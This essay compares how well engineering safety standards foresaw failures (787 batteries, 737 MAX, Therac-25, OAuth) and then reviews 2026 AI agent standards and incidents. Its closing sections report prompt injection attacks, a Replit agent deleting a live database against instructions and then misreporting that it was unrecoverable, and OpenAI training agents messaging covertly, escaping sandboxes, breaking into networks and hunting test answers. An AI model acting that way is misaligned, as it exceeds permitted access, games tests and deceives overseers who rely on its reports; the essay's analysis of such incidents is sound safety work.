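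Boeing had also assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would not spread to the others. In a 2006 test, GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell of an early version of the battery. The cell released smoke and its neighbours warmed up, but they did not vent. Boeing took this as evidence that the damage would stay in one cell, and its safety assessment treated overcharging as the only known way to start a fire. After the 2013 failures, investigators repeated the test under other conditions:

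| Test | Case earthed, as on the aircraft | Temperature | Overheating spread to other cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | about 10–15°C | No |
| US investigators | No | 70°C | Yes, to all of them |
| Japanese investigators | Yes | 70°C | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | Yes | 30°C | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | No | 30°C | No |

The battery's maximum operating temperature was 70°C. The earth wire mattered because an overheated cell could swell until it touched a metal bar, sending a large current through the case. Arcs from that current then heated other cells. The Japan Transport Safety Board concluded that this very likely happened in the Takamatsu battery. A few more trials in 2006, with the battery connected as it would be on the aircraft, would probably have revealed the problem. Boeing instead presented the single result to the FAA, and the certification tests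 then omitted internal short circuits.

The NTSB's summary, *Boeing 787 Battery Fire*, blames Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of an internal short circuit. The full report also criticises the FAA for missing the weakness. Nobody had linked each special condition to the assumptions and tests meant to satisfy it, so reviewers could easily overlook that the second condition had no test. The FAA had delegated some of the review to Boeing employees.

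The hazard was on the FAA's list, and GS Yuasa had put space and insulation between the cells to contain it. This is another case of "foreseen but safeguard inadequate", and the approval process did not reveal the problem. DO-311, a 2008 industry standard for aircraft lithium batteries, had the same gap. It required severe overcharging tests but gave no procedure for simulating an internal short circuit.

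Regulators grounded the 787 until Boeing had modified the batteries and enclosed them in steel boxes that vent outside the aircraft. In January 2014 a cell vented in a parked 787 at Narita, near Tokyo. The other seven cells kept working and the box kept the fumes out of the cabin, so the redesign had made a failure much less dangerous. But the fleet had now had three venting events in about 250,000 flight hours, far more than the 0.025 that Boeing's figure implied.

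### Correct software with the wrong requirements

DO-178, the main standard for airborne software, first appeared in the early 1980s. Its defenders often point out that no airliner has had a fatal crash because its software failed to meet its requirements. The lack of a well-established counterexample after more than 40 years is impressive. However, Graydon and Holloway doubt that such a record shows the standard works.

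The claim is also narrow, because DO-178 mainly concerns whether developers turn requirements into code correctly. Other engineers, following separate guidance, decide what the software should do. Software can therefore endanger an aircraft without a coding mistake, as happened in October 2008, when a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched sharply downwards off Western Australia. More than 100 people were injured, but nobody died. A faulty unit had sent false spikes in the data on the wing's angle to the oncoming air, and the method Airbus had designed for filtering out such spikes could not handle two of them 1.2 seconds apart.

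For the 737 MAX, Boeing fitted larger engines to an old design, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. It added software called MCAS to push the nose down in those conditions. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing gave MCAS more power during development and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. False readings from that sensor led to the crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

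MCAS did what Boeing had specified. The requirements allowed it to push the nose down repeatedly in response to readings from one faulty sensor, and Boeing expected pilots to recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. Checking the code more carefully against those requirements would not have prevented either crash.

Boeing misjudged the severity of an MCAS failure on the 737 MAX more than its frequency. It had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", which allows one per 100,000 flight hours. The MAX had made roughly half a million flights by March 2019. At two hours each, that is a million hours, so the target would have allowed about ten activations. Only three are known, including one on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, whose crew regained control. MCAS may therefore have met its numerical target while causing two fatal crashes. If Boeing had classed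 the failure as catastrophic, the target would have been 10,000 times stricter, and a design relying on a single sensor could not have met it.

Approval rules gave the FAA a chance to catch this, but Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on its behalf. Barkett and colleagues cite a congressional investigation that found FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' objections. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that an unmodified MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash happened about three months after the estimate.

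### Why the software record might be good

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, a workshop paper (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014), offers an explanation for DO-178's success. The standard sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for Level D. But developers do not expect the final checks to find faults, and finding many would cast doubt on how they had built the software. On this account, the checks are useful because they raise confidence that the software contains no dangerous fault.

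Let p be the probability that the software is free of such faults, and f the chance that it fails on any one flight if it is not. The probability of n flights without a failure is

p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ

Only the second term shrinks as flights accumulate. Suppose p is 0.99 and faulty software would fail once in a million flights. Over 100 million flights, faulty software would almost certainly fail, yet the chance of no failure is still 99%. Testing alone could not establish that 99% figure, because it would take far too many flights.

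Certifiers also need some protection in case the software does have a fault. Rushby and colleagues calculate that, if p is above 0.9, a record of r flights without failure supports a reasonably confident prediction of no failures up to a total of about 10r flights. A thousand failure-free test flights would cover the first 10,000 flights, and those, if also free of failure, would cover the first 100,000. Five steps of this kind reach 100 million flights. A new aircraft normally enters service in small numbers, so its record can grow along with the fleet.

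This plausibly explains why a standard might work even though nobody can measure its effect directly. Rushby and colleagues present it as a theory to test. The hardest part is finding p, and they suggest either asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems would ever fail because of a particular kind of mistake, or counting systems that have been in service without such failures.

The 737 MAX shows that p has to cover mistakes in the requirements as well as in the code. Checking code against requirements raises confidence only in the code. If the code is 99% likely to be correct and the requirements are 95% likely to be safe, the chance that both hold is 94%, assuming the two are independent. Test flights would have added little protection. At the MAX's eventual rate of two crashes in half a million flights, 1,000 test flights had about a 0.4% chance of including a crash.

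A more recent incident came closer to testing the claim about DO-178. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly lost height and diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people needed hospital treatment. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer, and in late November it called for immediate changes to about 6,000 aircraft. Most needed only a return to an earlier version of the software, which suggests that an update had made them more vulnerable. Changes after release also caused most of the early software recalls of medical devices. Since nobody died, the incident left DO-178's record intact. It is hard to judge without seeing the software's requirements whether the software failed to meet them or they specified too little protection against radiation.

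## Which features went with a good fit

Airliner software has a much better safety record than the 787's batteries, although the same agency approved both. Several writers on accidents have offered explanations for differences like this. They wrote mostly about accidents in general, but each explanation implies a prediction about standards written before any incident.

### Rival explanations and their predictions

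In *Success Through Failure*, the engineer and historian Henry Petroski argues that engineers learn mainly from failure. John Roebling studied the many early suspension bridges that wind had brought down, then designed his Niagara railway bridge of 1854 with a heavy deck, a stiffening truss and steadying cables. His Brooklyn Bridge, completed in 1883, used the same principles, but later engineers treated it as a success to copy. Over the next half century they dropped the cables, then the truss and finally the weight. In 1940 the slender Tacoma Narrows Bridge twisted in the wind and collapsed four months after it opened. Northwestern University (2012) reports Petroski's warning that a few years of success can erase a century of lessons. If he is right, we would expect a standard to fit well when its drafters know of failures in similar products, and we would expect engineers to become careless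 about its safeguards after a long run without accidents.

*Accidents, Normal*, by the sociologist Charles Perrow, is more pessimistic. Perrow calls a system complex if its parts can affect one another in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled if a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can replace an absent one. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, so several small failures can combine in a way that nobody anticipated. Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island, three of which had happened before. Operators could have handled any one of the four by itself.

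Combinations of failures are hard to list because there are so many of them. If 1,000 parts can each fail in one way, there are 1,000 single failures, about 500,000 pairs and about 41 billion sets of four. Perrow's theory therefore predicts that standards will miss the worst accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems, however careful the drafters are.

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson accept that complexity and coupling raise the risk of accidents. But they object that the only engineering remedy Perrow considers is redundancy (backup parts), which adds complexity. Designers can also remove a hazard or simplify the system. Some safeguards work whatever the cause, as lifeboats do when a ship sinks.

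In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist John Downer (2010) describes accidents that come from a single reasonable belief that proves false. In April 1988, an 18-foot section of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines 737 at 24,000 feet, killing a flight attendant. Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into small panels edged with straps meant to stop a crack from spreading. The design could tolerate a 40-inch crack, and engineers believed that inspectors would find any fatigue crack long before it reached that length. But where salt water had got between badly bonded sheets of metal, tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into one.

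Downer argues that every test leaves out some feature of the real world, and that nobody can be certain the omission is harmless. He expects accidents caused by false beliefs that tests didn't reveal mostly in highly innovative systems. Such a belief should keep causing accidents until someone corrects it, after which safety improves, whereas the chance combinations of failures that Perrow describes should hardly ever recur and teach engineers little. Downer's account therefore predicts that the first standards in a new field will fit later failures poorly, and that the fit will improve as experience accumulates.

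Nancy Leveson, who also investigated the Therac-25, thinks better analysis could find many of these problems in advance. Her paper *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) treats safety as a matter of control. An accident can happen even when every part works, if an operator or a program acts on a mistaken model of what is happening. At Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands, which exploded in 2014, an automatic device closed to keep liquid out of the exhaust system, as its designers intended, and trapped gas in the reactor. Everyone believed the catalyst could not react with the liquid used to warm it. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated them.

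Analysts using Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), map who or what controls each process and work out how each command could be unsafe. She writes in the *STPA Handbook* that the method can reveal "unknown unknowns" early in development, which Downer would doubt. Her account implies that standards focused on broken parts will miss failures caused by interactions between parts, and that standards focused on control will catch more of them.

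The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote the letter *Trial Without Error* on 1 April 1979, four days after the Three Mile Island accident began. He argued that possible evils are endless, so guarding against all of them uses up the resources needed to deal with the one that happens. He preferred to guard against the most likely or most dangerous failures and to rely on "resilience", the ability to recover, for the rest. His later book, *Searching for Safety*, accepts that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm but holds that resilience is usually better. By this reasoning, a short standard with quick repair should do better than a long one with slow repair.

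Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people knew about the hazards behind major disasters but failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. If they are right, the outcome "not foreseen" should be rare.

### The cases compared

The table lists the main failures in the technologies covered so far. Repair times are measured from the first known incident or public demonstration. A dash means there is no clear date or the column does not apply. Withdrawing a product from use counts as a fix to the product.

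| Failure | Who had described it beforehand | Outcome | Time to fix the product | Time to a general rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False web certificates | Ellison and Schneier, outside critics | Left out of scope | Days, by removing DigiNotar | 11 years |
| Browsers accept revoked certificates | The drafters of 1988 and 1993 | Safeguard unused | Unfinished | Already existed |
| Guessed TCP sequence numbers | Morris and Bellovin | Safeguard unused | Unfinished | 17 years |
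| False error messages | Bellovin | Largely prevented | — | Months after his warning |
| False internet routes | Bellovin | Left out of scope | Unfinished | 15 years |
| Guessed OAuth tokens | The 2013 authors | Prevented | — | Already existed |
| OAuth mix-up attack | Nobody known | Not foreseen | — | 6 years |
| Google Docs scam | DeMarre, a developer | Safeguard inadequate | 2 months | None yet |
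| Tokens stolen from Klue | The 2013 authors | Safeguard inadequate | — | Advice only |
| Remote control of a Jeep | University researchers | Left out of scope | Days | 6 years |
| Uber crash in Tempe | Drafters of a later standard | Left out of scope | — | 4 years |
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian | UL 4600's drafters, in general terms | Safeguard inadequate | 1 month | — |
| Robotaxis stall in Wuhan | UL 4600's drafters, in general terms | Safeguard inadequate | — | Final draft in 11 weeks |
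| Therac-25 overdoses | The maker's analysts, who excluded programming errors | Left out of scope | 2 years | 11 years |
| Implants open to hacking | University researchers | Left out of scope | — | 6 years |
| Three Mile Island | Rasmussen's team | Safeguard inadequate | — | Under 2 years |
| 787 battery failures | The FAA | Safeguard inadequate | 3 months | — |
| 737 MAX crashes | Boeing's analysts, who underrated the danger | Safeguard inadequate | 2 years | — |

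Two of the 18 failures were wholly or largely prevented. Two had a safeguard that people did not use, seven had an inadequate one and six fell outside the scope. Only the mix-up attack seems to have surprised everyone. This agrees with Kroll and colleagues, but it is easy to find somebody who described a failure beforehand, because experts issue many warnings and people tend to remember those that came true. Drafters have to pick out the important warnings without knowing what will happen.

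The evidence supports Perrow's theory less than Three Mile Island might suggest. The central part of that accident, a stuck valve and a mistaken response, had already occurred at Davis-Besse, so a rule about it was possible, although Downer writes that the same plant could run for ten thousand years without repeating the exact combination of failures. The Wuhan stoppage shows tight coupling, since up to 100 cars stopped together, but the reported cause was one lost connection, not an obscure combination of failures.

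The mix-up attack is the best example of the reasonable but false belief that Downer describes. OAuth was designed on the assumption that an impostor would have to fake a server's address. The 787 battery fits less well, because a few more tests would probably have shown that Boeing's belief was wrong.

Leveson's account covers the most rows. In at least six, including the Uber, Cruise and 737 MAX cases, the software did what its designers had specified. But almost any accident can look like a failure of control afterwards, so the number of matches is weak evidence. A better test comes from a fertiliser plant, where separate expert teams used STPA and HAZOP, an older method that looks for deviations such as "no flow". The HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed the need to shut off a gas supply when another unit tripped, and this omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Leveson calls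 this the most scientific comparison with HAZOP so far, but it covers only one system and she devised STPA.

Wildavsky's advice to rely on resilience worked for the 787, whose batteries Boeing redesigned after two failures that killed nobody. Resilience was not enough for the 737 MAX. The first failure to attract wide attention killed everyone on board, and other MAXs kept flying until a second crash. Recovery isn't automatic either, since 17 years passed without a general rule on TCP sequence numbers.

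### Features that went with foresight

Petroski's prediction about earlier failures describes fairly well what drafters noticed. By 2013 attackers had exploited guessable numbers in TCP and DNS, and OAuth guidance recommended tokens with at least 128 random bits. Issuers and browser makers adopted common rules for certificates within months of the DigiNotar break-in. But a known failure did not always lead to a remedy. After Davis-Besse, for example, a warning went undelivered.

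People also learn little from a failure if a safeguard hides it, as the Therac-20's protective circuits hid its editing fault. AECL left many such safeguards out of the Therac-25, much as bridge designers had removed Roebling's safeguards.

A record of success in an apparently similar product can be more misleading than no record at all. The failure prediction for the 787's batteries rested on such a record. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that the 737 MAX's new subsystem had worked well on a military tanker, the KC-46. The MAX version differed in important ways.

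Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, attributes aviation's safety to tens of millions of flights in aircraft of very similar design. Engineers investigated each accident closely, and what they learned still applied to the next model. This explanation is plausible but of limited help to people drafting standards, because products need to be similar in whatever respect later causes trouble, and drafters may not yet know which respect that is.

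Drafters were somewhat better at foreseeing faults in the product they were specifying than in the organisations around it. X.509's drafters planned for stolen keys but assumed that certificate issuers would behave properly. The hospital workshops on blood thinners similarly overlooked handovers to other services. Committees usually have authority over a product and may treat the organisations around it as someone else's responsibility.

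Aviation provides the clearest evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide safety engineering into eight steps, from describing the system's environment to arguing that the finished system is safe. They report that investigators traced every accident to a modern aircraft to wrong or incomplete safety requirements, sometimes along with wider failures in the organisations involved, and none to a failure to check that the system met those requirements. They also warn against drawing a system's boundary around the equipment alone.

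A fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016 shows how a system boundary can leave out the driver. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) quotes the NTSB's finding that the car's automation was not designed to identify the truck crossing its path. The design also let the driver stop paying attention for long periods.

The distinction between devices and organisations has clear exceptions. The mix-up attack exploited the OAuth protocol itself, and the 787's short circuits happened inside the battery. Kent's 1993 rules, however, covered an organisational problem by allowing for employees who changed jobs. Drafters' attention to organisations therefore only moderately predicts what they will foresee.

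A broad scope increased foresight almost by definition. Six of the 18 failures fell outside the relevant standard, and a wider scope would have covered most of them. But a broad scope did not ensure that a safeguard worked. UL 4600 is very broad, and the Cruise and Wuhan failures still count as "safeguard inadequate". The standard is voluntary, and Cruise and Baidu may not have applied it fully, so neither case shows how well it works when a company follows it.

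Broad standards also have drawbacks. In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards* (1998), Fenton and Neil found more than 250 software standards and complained that most tried to cover the whole of development. The resulting documents were so large and disorganised that developers generally didn't use them. Fenton and Neil found no evidence that any existing standard improved products cost-effectively, and they were more worried that the wording of most standards made it impossible to test whether they did.

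### Features that went with prevention

In ten of the 18 cases, the relevant standard or the analysis done under it at least mentioned the hazard, but only two of those ten failures were prevented. Prevented failures rarely leave a record, so these counts don't give a success rate, but they suggest that foreseeing a hazard was not enough on its own to prevent a failure.

Prevention is harder against an adaptive attacker, who can choose the conditions that trigger a fault. A low probability of failure protects against accidents but does little to stop such an attacker. For example, someone who understood the counter behind the Therac-25 fault at Yakima could have waited for the right moment and triggered the fault every time.

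The presence of attackers had less effect on foresight. Bellovin and the OAuth specification had listed many of the attacks that followed. Attackers often got past particular safeguards, as when the group behind the Klue theft switched from tricking users to stealing tokens from suppliers. But long random tokens have remained hard to guess, because their strength does not depend on what attackers try next. The deadliest failures in the table, the 737 MAX crashes, involved no attacker, so the presence of attackers cannot explain poor fit in general.

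Quick repair was most closely linked to having a party that was able and willing to refuse the product. In five of the seven rows that give a repair time, the fix took three months or less. In the other two, the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX, it took about two years. In all seven, a company or regulator could change the product or stop its use. But nobody could make every vendor replace its TCP software, and some products still had the weakness in 2020.

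General rules took much longer. The nine with a date took from under two years to 17 years, with a median of six. The two repair columns measure different jobs, so the power to refuse does not explain the whole gap between them. In the Jeep case, Chrysler recalled the cars within days, but the industry's security standard took six years.

The power to refuse approval helped much less before an incident. The NRC, the FDA and the FAA all approved products in the table that later failed. A regulator needs independent information as well as legal power, but the FDA and the FAA relied heavily on comparisons with older products or on the maker's own analysis. At Moerdijk, Dutch inspectors mainly checked that Shell had the right documents, with a few spot checks on whether staff followed them. Leveson says the inspectors overlooked conduct that they could have treated as violations.

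Willingness to refuse also depends on what a refusal costs, which is why browser makers dropped DigiNotar much faster than Symantec.

Some safeguards went unused partly because of the burden they placed on the people who had to use them. StartCom, for example, charged its customers a fee for revocation, and browser makers could lose users over it. Perrow describes a large reinsurance company that found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by choosing safe properties. It cut its inspectors and accepted riskier buildings, and the public suffered more fires and explosions.

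Misplaced costs explain the two rows with unused safeguards better than the seven with inadequate ones. The repair for guessed sequence numbers was cheap, but a vendor had little to gain in sales from making it because customers could not easily see the weakness. The prospect of huge losses also did not lead Boeing to design MCAS safely.

Public incident reports accompanied steady improvement in web certificates, where browser makers can respond by changing the rules or removing an issuer. Aviation has a similar arrangement. But publication alone achieved little in other fields. The warnings from Morris and DeMarre had been public for years before the attacks they described.

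Readers can also learn the wrong lesson from accident reports. Perrow says that investigators tend to blame operators first, because better training is cheaper than redesigning the system. And when they find certain conditions after an accident, they rarely look for plants that had the same conditions and no accident, so they may miss another factor that made the difference.

Regular revision matters even before an accident, because a sound assumption can become outdated. Downer argues that when engineers designed the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, its flood defences matched the best available knowledge of earthquakes. He concedes that this may no longer have been true by 2011, when a tsunami overwhelmed the defences. The assumption about the catalyst at Moerdijk also became outdated when the catalyst changed. The changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell plants,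 though none of them exploded.

### Prescriptive and goal-based standards

*Towards Assessing Necessary Competence* (Holloway and Johnson, 2014) distinguishes prescriptive standards, which place specific requirements on how developers work, from goal-based standards, which leave the method open but require a rigorous argument that the system is safe. The same distinction applies to product rules, where "use at least 128 random bits" is prescriptive and "make tokens hard to guess" is a goal.

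Supporters of goal-based standards say prescriptive rules slow new technology, including technology that would improve safety. Critics reply that a regulator would have to understand any method a developer might choose and judge arguments well. Holloway and Johnson found no empirical answer. They proposed a survey of regulators followed by small experiments, but doubted that many regulators would take part.

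Fenton and Neil suggest matching a standard's wording to the maturity of the technology. When engineers know which designs work, a standard can prescribe them, and an assessor only has to check that a product conforms. When a system is unfamiliar, someone has to assess the risks it poses in its intended use. Fenton and Neil cite the inquiry into the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which recommended that each operator in the North Sea present a safety case.

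The cases give some support to both prescriptive and goal-based standards. DO-178 is mostly prescriptive and has an excellent record. The IETF's specific instructions on error messages also worked. The 787's special condition on battery heat set a goal, but nobody linked it to an adequate test. UL 4600 has a similar weakness, because it sets no pass or fail criteria.

Precise rules can also direct attention to the wrong place, as the 1974 reactor rule did by emphasising large pipe breaks. And in 2020 nobody could have written detailed rules for every manoeuvre of a driverless car.

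Experience probably explains part of the good fit that seems to come from prescriptive wording. Mature industries tend to have prescriptive standards because they have had time to learn what works. A fair test would compare two standards for equally new products, one prescriptive and one not, but none of the cases allows that comparison.

Drafters can check some of the reasoning in a standard without waiting for incidents. Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, did this for the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. They began with the claim users want the standard to support, that an evaluated product is secure enough. They then wrote out how each requirement was meant to support that claim and looked for hidden assumptions, gaps and well-known fallacies.

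The study found 121 issues with using the Common Criteria in this way, from vague wording to missing evidence that would have greatly increased confidence. Experts had already reviewed and revised the standard several times, so ordinary review had missed many of these problems or left them unfixed. The study did not test whether the issues led to security failures. It shows that critics can find weak links between requirements and goals in advance, and a missing link of this kind allowed the 787's battery to be approved.

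### How far the comparison can be trusted

The sample is small, and the table includes only well-documented failures and near-failures. Perrow's complaint about accident investigations applies here too, because a proper test would also include standards with the same features that no serious incident followed.

The rows are also related, and they cover only seven fields. Three come directly from Bellovin's paper, four from OAuth, and three from robotaxis or their test vehicles. The verdicts also depend on judgement. Someone else might class the Therac-25 overdoses as "safeguard inadequate" because the fault tree did include the wrong beam.

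Eight yes-or-no features can occur in 256 combinations, so 18 related cases are too few to separate their effects. A feature could also match the good fits by chance. Suppose the fit was good in four of the seven fields and poor in the other three. A feature present in four fields at random would have a 1 in 35 chance of being in exactly the four with a good fit. With eight such independent features, the chance that at least one would match is 1 − (34/35)⁸, or about 21%.

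These features tend to occur together. Airliner software has a strong regulator, public accident reports, long experience with similar designs and mostly prescriptive rules. Early TCP software had no regulator, no organised incident reports and no buyers who could easily see the weakness. Because the two cases differ in several features at once, comparing them cannot show which mattered most.

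## AI agent standards of 2026 set against the incidents so far

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools toward a goal, for example by editing files, sending email or buying things. Companies were already selling agents when the first standards for them appeared in 2025. More standards and drafts followed in 2026, and so did a series of serious incidents. A standard or draft deserves credit only for failures that it covered before they happened.

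### The main texts and what they cover

NIST has produced most of the American texts. On 8 January 2026 it asked the public how to secure AI agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) divides the new risks into three groups:

- attacks through the data that a model reads or learns from, including prompt injection, in which someone plants text where an agent will read it so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions
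- backdoors that someone has deliberately built into a model
- harmful behaviour by models that nobody has tampered with, for example because they pursue the wrong objective or satisfy the letter of a task while defeating its purpose.

The third group shows that US officials had considered that an agent could cause harm without an attacker six months before the most serious incident of 2026. But the request covers such behaviour only where it threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, and none of its questions is about containing a model during training or testing.

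NIST also excluded comments on people who use agents to carry out cyberattacks, because a separate document covered such attacks. The AI company Anthropic had already reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-backed group had used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations.

NIST's request for information drew more than 80 substantive comments, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that existing security principles need adapting. Most commenters wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks rather than start a new one, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security* criticises the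 third group of risks as too narrow. The Princeton researchers found that an agent often produces different results when it repeats a task under identical conditions, and they therefore argue that an agent can be a threat without pursuing a wrong objective.

NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* launched a wider programme on 17 February. It promises support for industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity, but sets no requirements. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks are not binding but often influence purchasing rules and the supervision of regulated firms such as banks.

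A concept paper from the same month proposed using existing identity and access standards to establish which agent is acting and what it may do. NIST staff continued this work in two blog posts, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, August 2026) and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 27 October 2026). Identity rules can limit the damage an agent does, but a correctly identified agent can still misuse the access it has.

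The newest NIST text, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), is a draft list of attacks and defences, dated 9 November and open for comment until 18 December. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and includes a new index to them. The draft classifies attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can do, so it does not cover harm that occurs without an attacker.

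Several other bodies have published texts that apply to agents:

- The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Its authorization rules build on OAuth. A tool's server must reject tokens issued for a different server and must not pass a client's token on to other services. The rules don't govern what an agent does with access that its user meant to give it, and servers may leave authorization out altogether.
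- OWASP, a non-profit software security group, put prompt injection first in its November 2024 list of risks for applications built on language models. That list also included "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. OWASP's December 2025 list for agents ranks goal hijacking first and "rogue agents" tenth and last.
- Singapore's framework for organisations that deploy agents covers wrong, unauthorised and unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems.
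- The European Union's AI Act does not mention agents by name and exempts most research and testing before a product reaches the market. A voluntary code for developers of the most capable general-purpose models lists loss of control among four major risks. ETSI, a European standards body, has published a security standard for AI that covers poisoned training data and prompt injection.
- ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, describes how an organisation should manage AI risks, but the organisation draws up its own list of them.

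| Text | Date | Legal status | Covers harm without an attacker? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | Voluntary, with certification available | Only if the organisation lists it |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024 | Binding, in stages | In general terms |
| MCP authorization rules | March 2025, revised that June and November | Optional part of an open specification | No |
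| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Voluntary | Yes |
| OWASP's list for agents | December 2025 | Voluntary | Yes, ranked last |
| NIST's request for information | 8 January 2026 | Questions only | Yes |
| Singapore's framework | January 2026 | Voluntary | Yes |
| ETSI's security standard | January 2026 | Voluntary | Mainly covers attacks |
| NIST's identity concept paper | February 2026 | Project proposal | Indirectly, by limiting access |
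| NIST, NSA and CISA's incident practices | October 2026 | Voluntary | Yes, as the main subject |
| NIST's identity tenets | 27 October 2026 | Blog post | At most indirectly |
| NIST's draft list of attacks | 9 November 2026 | Draft | No |

The AI Act is the only binding text in the table. Most of the others address organisations that build or use finished products, but most of the well-known incidents of 2026 happened while developers were training or testing their models.

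### What counts as a control incident

In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents involving AI agents. US officials had by then begun to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI", so the document calls them "SI agents". The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that it particularly concerns unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

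NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" by three conditions:

1. One or more agents take a significant action.
2. The action is "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it.
3. The action compromises a policy, control or security measure that the operator had imposed to define the task or keep humans in charge.

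The operator's limit can be explicit or implicit, and an event can count as an incident even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

Suppose a shop uses an agent to order stock, and the agent sends the shop's customer list to a supplier. The same data loss counts as prompt injection if the agent followed hidden instructions on the supplier's web page, and as a control incident if it sent the list on its own initiative because it expected faster delivery in return.

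The agencies count an attacker's orders as instructions, so a footnote says that actions resulting from prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor are not the primary cause of a control incident. The agencies' existing definition of a cybersecurity incident depends on what is harmed or threatened, whereas the definition of a control incident depends on where the action started. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without instructions causes both kinds of incident, while an unauthorised payment might be only a control incident.

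This separation is useful because some of the remedies differ. Screening out hostile text doesn't stop an agent from misbehaving on its own. But investigators may not know at first whether an attacker was involved, and limiting an agent's access helps in both cases.

The definition leaves each organisation to decide what is "significant", because the agencies left a common severity scale for future work. Implicit limits are also easier to recognise after something has gone wrong. Simple mistakes may not count, since an agent can carry out an authorised task badly without breaking any limit. The inconsistent behaviour that the Princeton researchers describe could therefore cause serious damage without counting as a control incident.

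### The first cases, in 2025

The best-known prompt injection cases of 2025 were mostly demonstrations. In June, Aim Security disclosed that text planted in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal a company's internal data. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers. In September, researchers found a similar flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce. They also discovered that a software package that let agents send email had been secretly copying users' messages to an outside address. Piller's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) cited both September cases.

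In December 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection might never be fully solved. OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025) classed this as a hazard rather than an incident, because nobody had reported specific harm. A case with real consequences followed in February 2026, when an intruder published an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding agent. Users downloaded it about 4,000 times before Cline's developers withdrew it. Security researchers linked the theft of Cline's publishing credentials to prompt injection against an agent that sorted bug reports.

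Other agents destroyed data without any attacker involved. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent then told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. In the same month Google's Gemini coding tool lost a user's files while trying to move them to a new folder.

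Under the October 2026 definition, the Replit case would probably be a control incident, because the agent broke an explicit instruction limiting its task. The Gemini case looks more like a mistake, because the user had asked the agent to move the files.

### OpenAI's cases in 2026

The most serious published incident happened inside OpenAI. In May and June 2026, the company was training research models in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). Agents working on separate tasks found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. In July, during cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, they broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained some private data and many access credentials. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

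The agents were mainly looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

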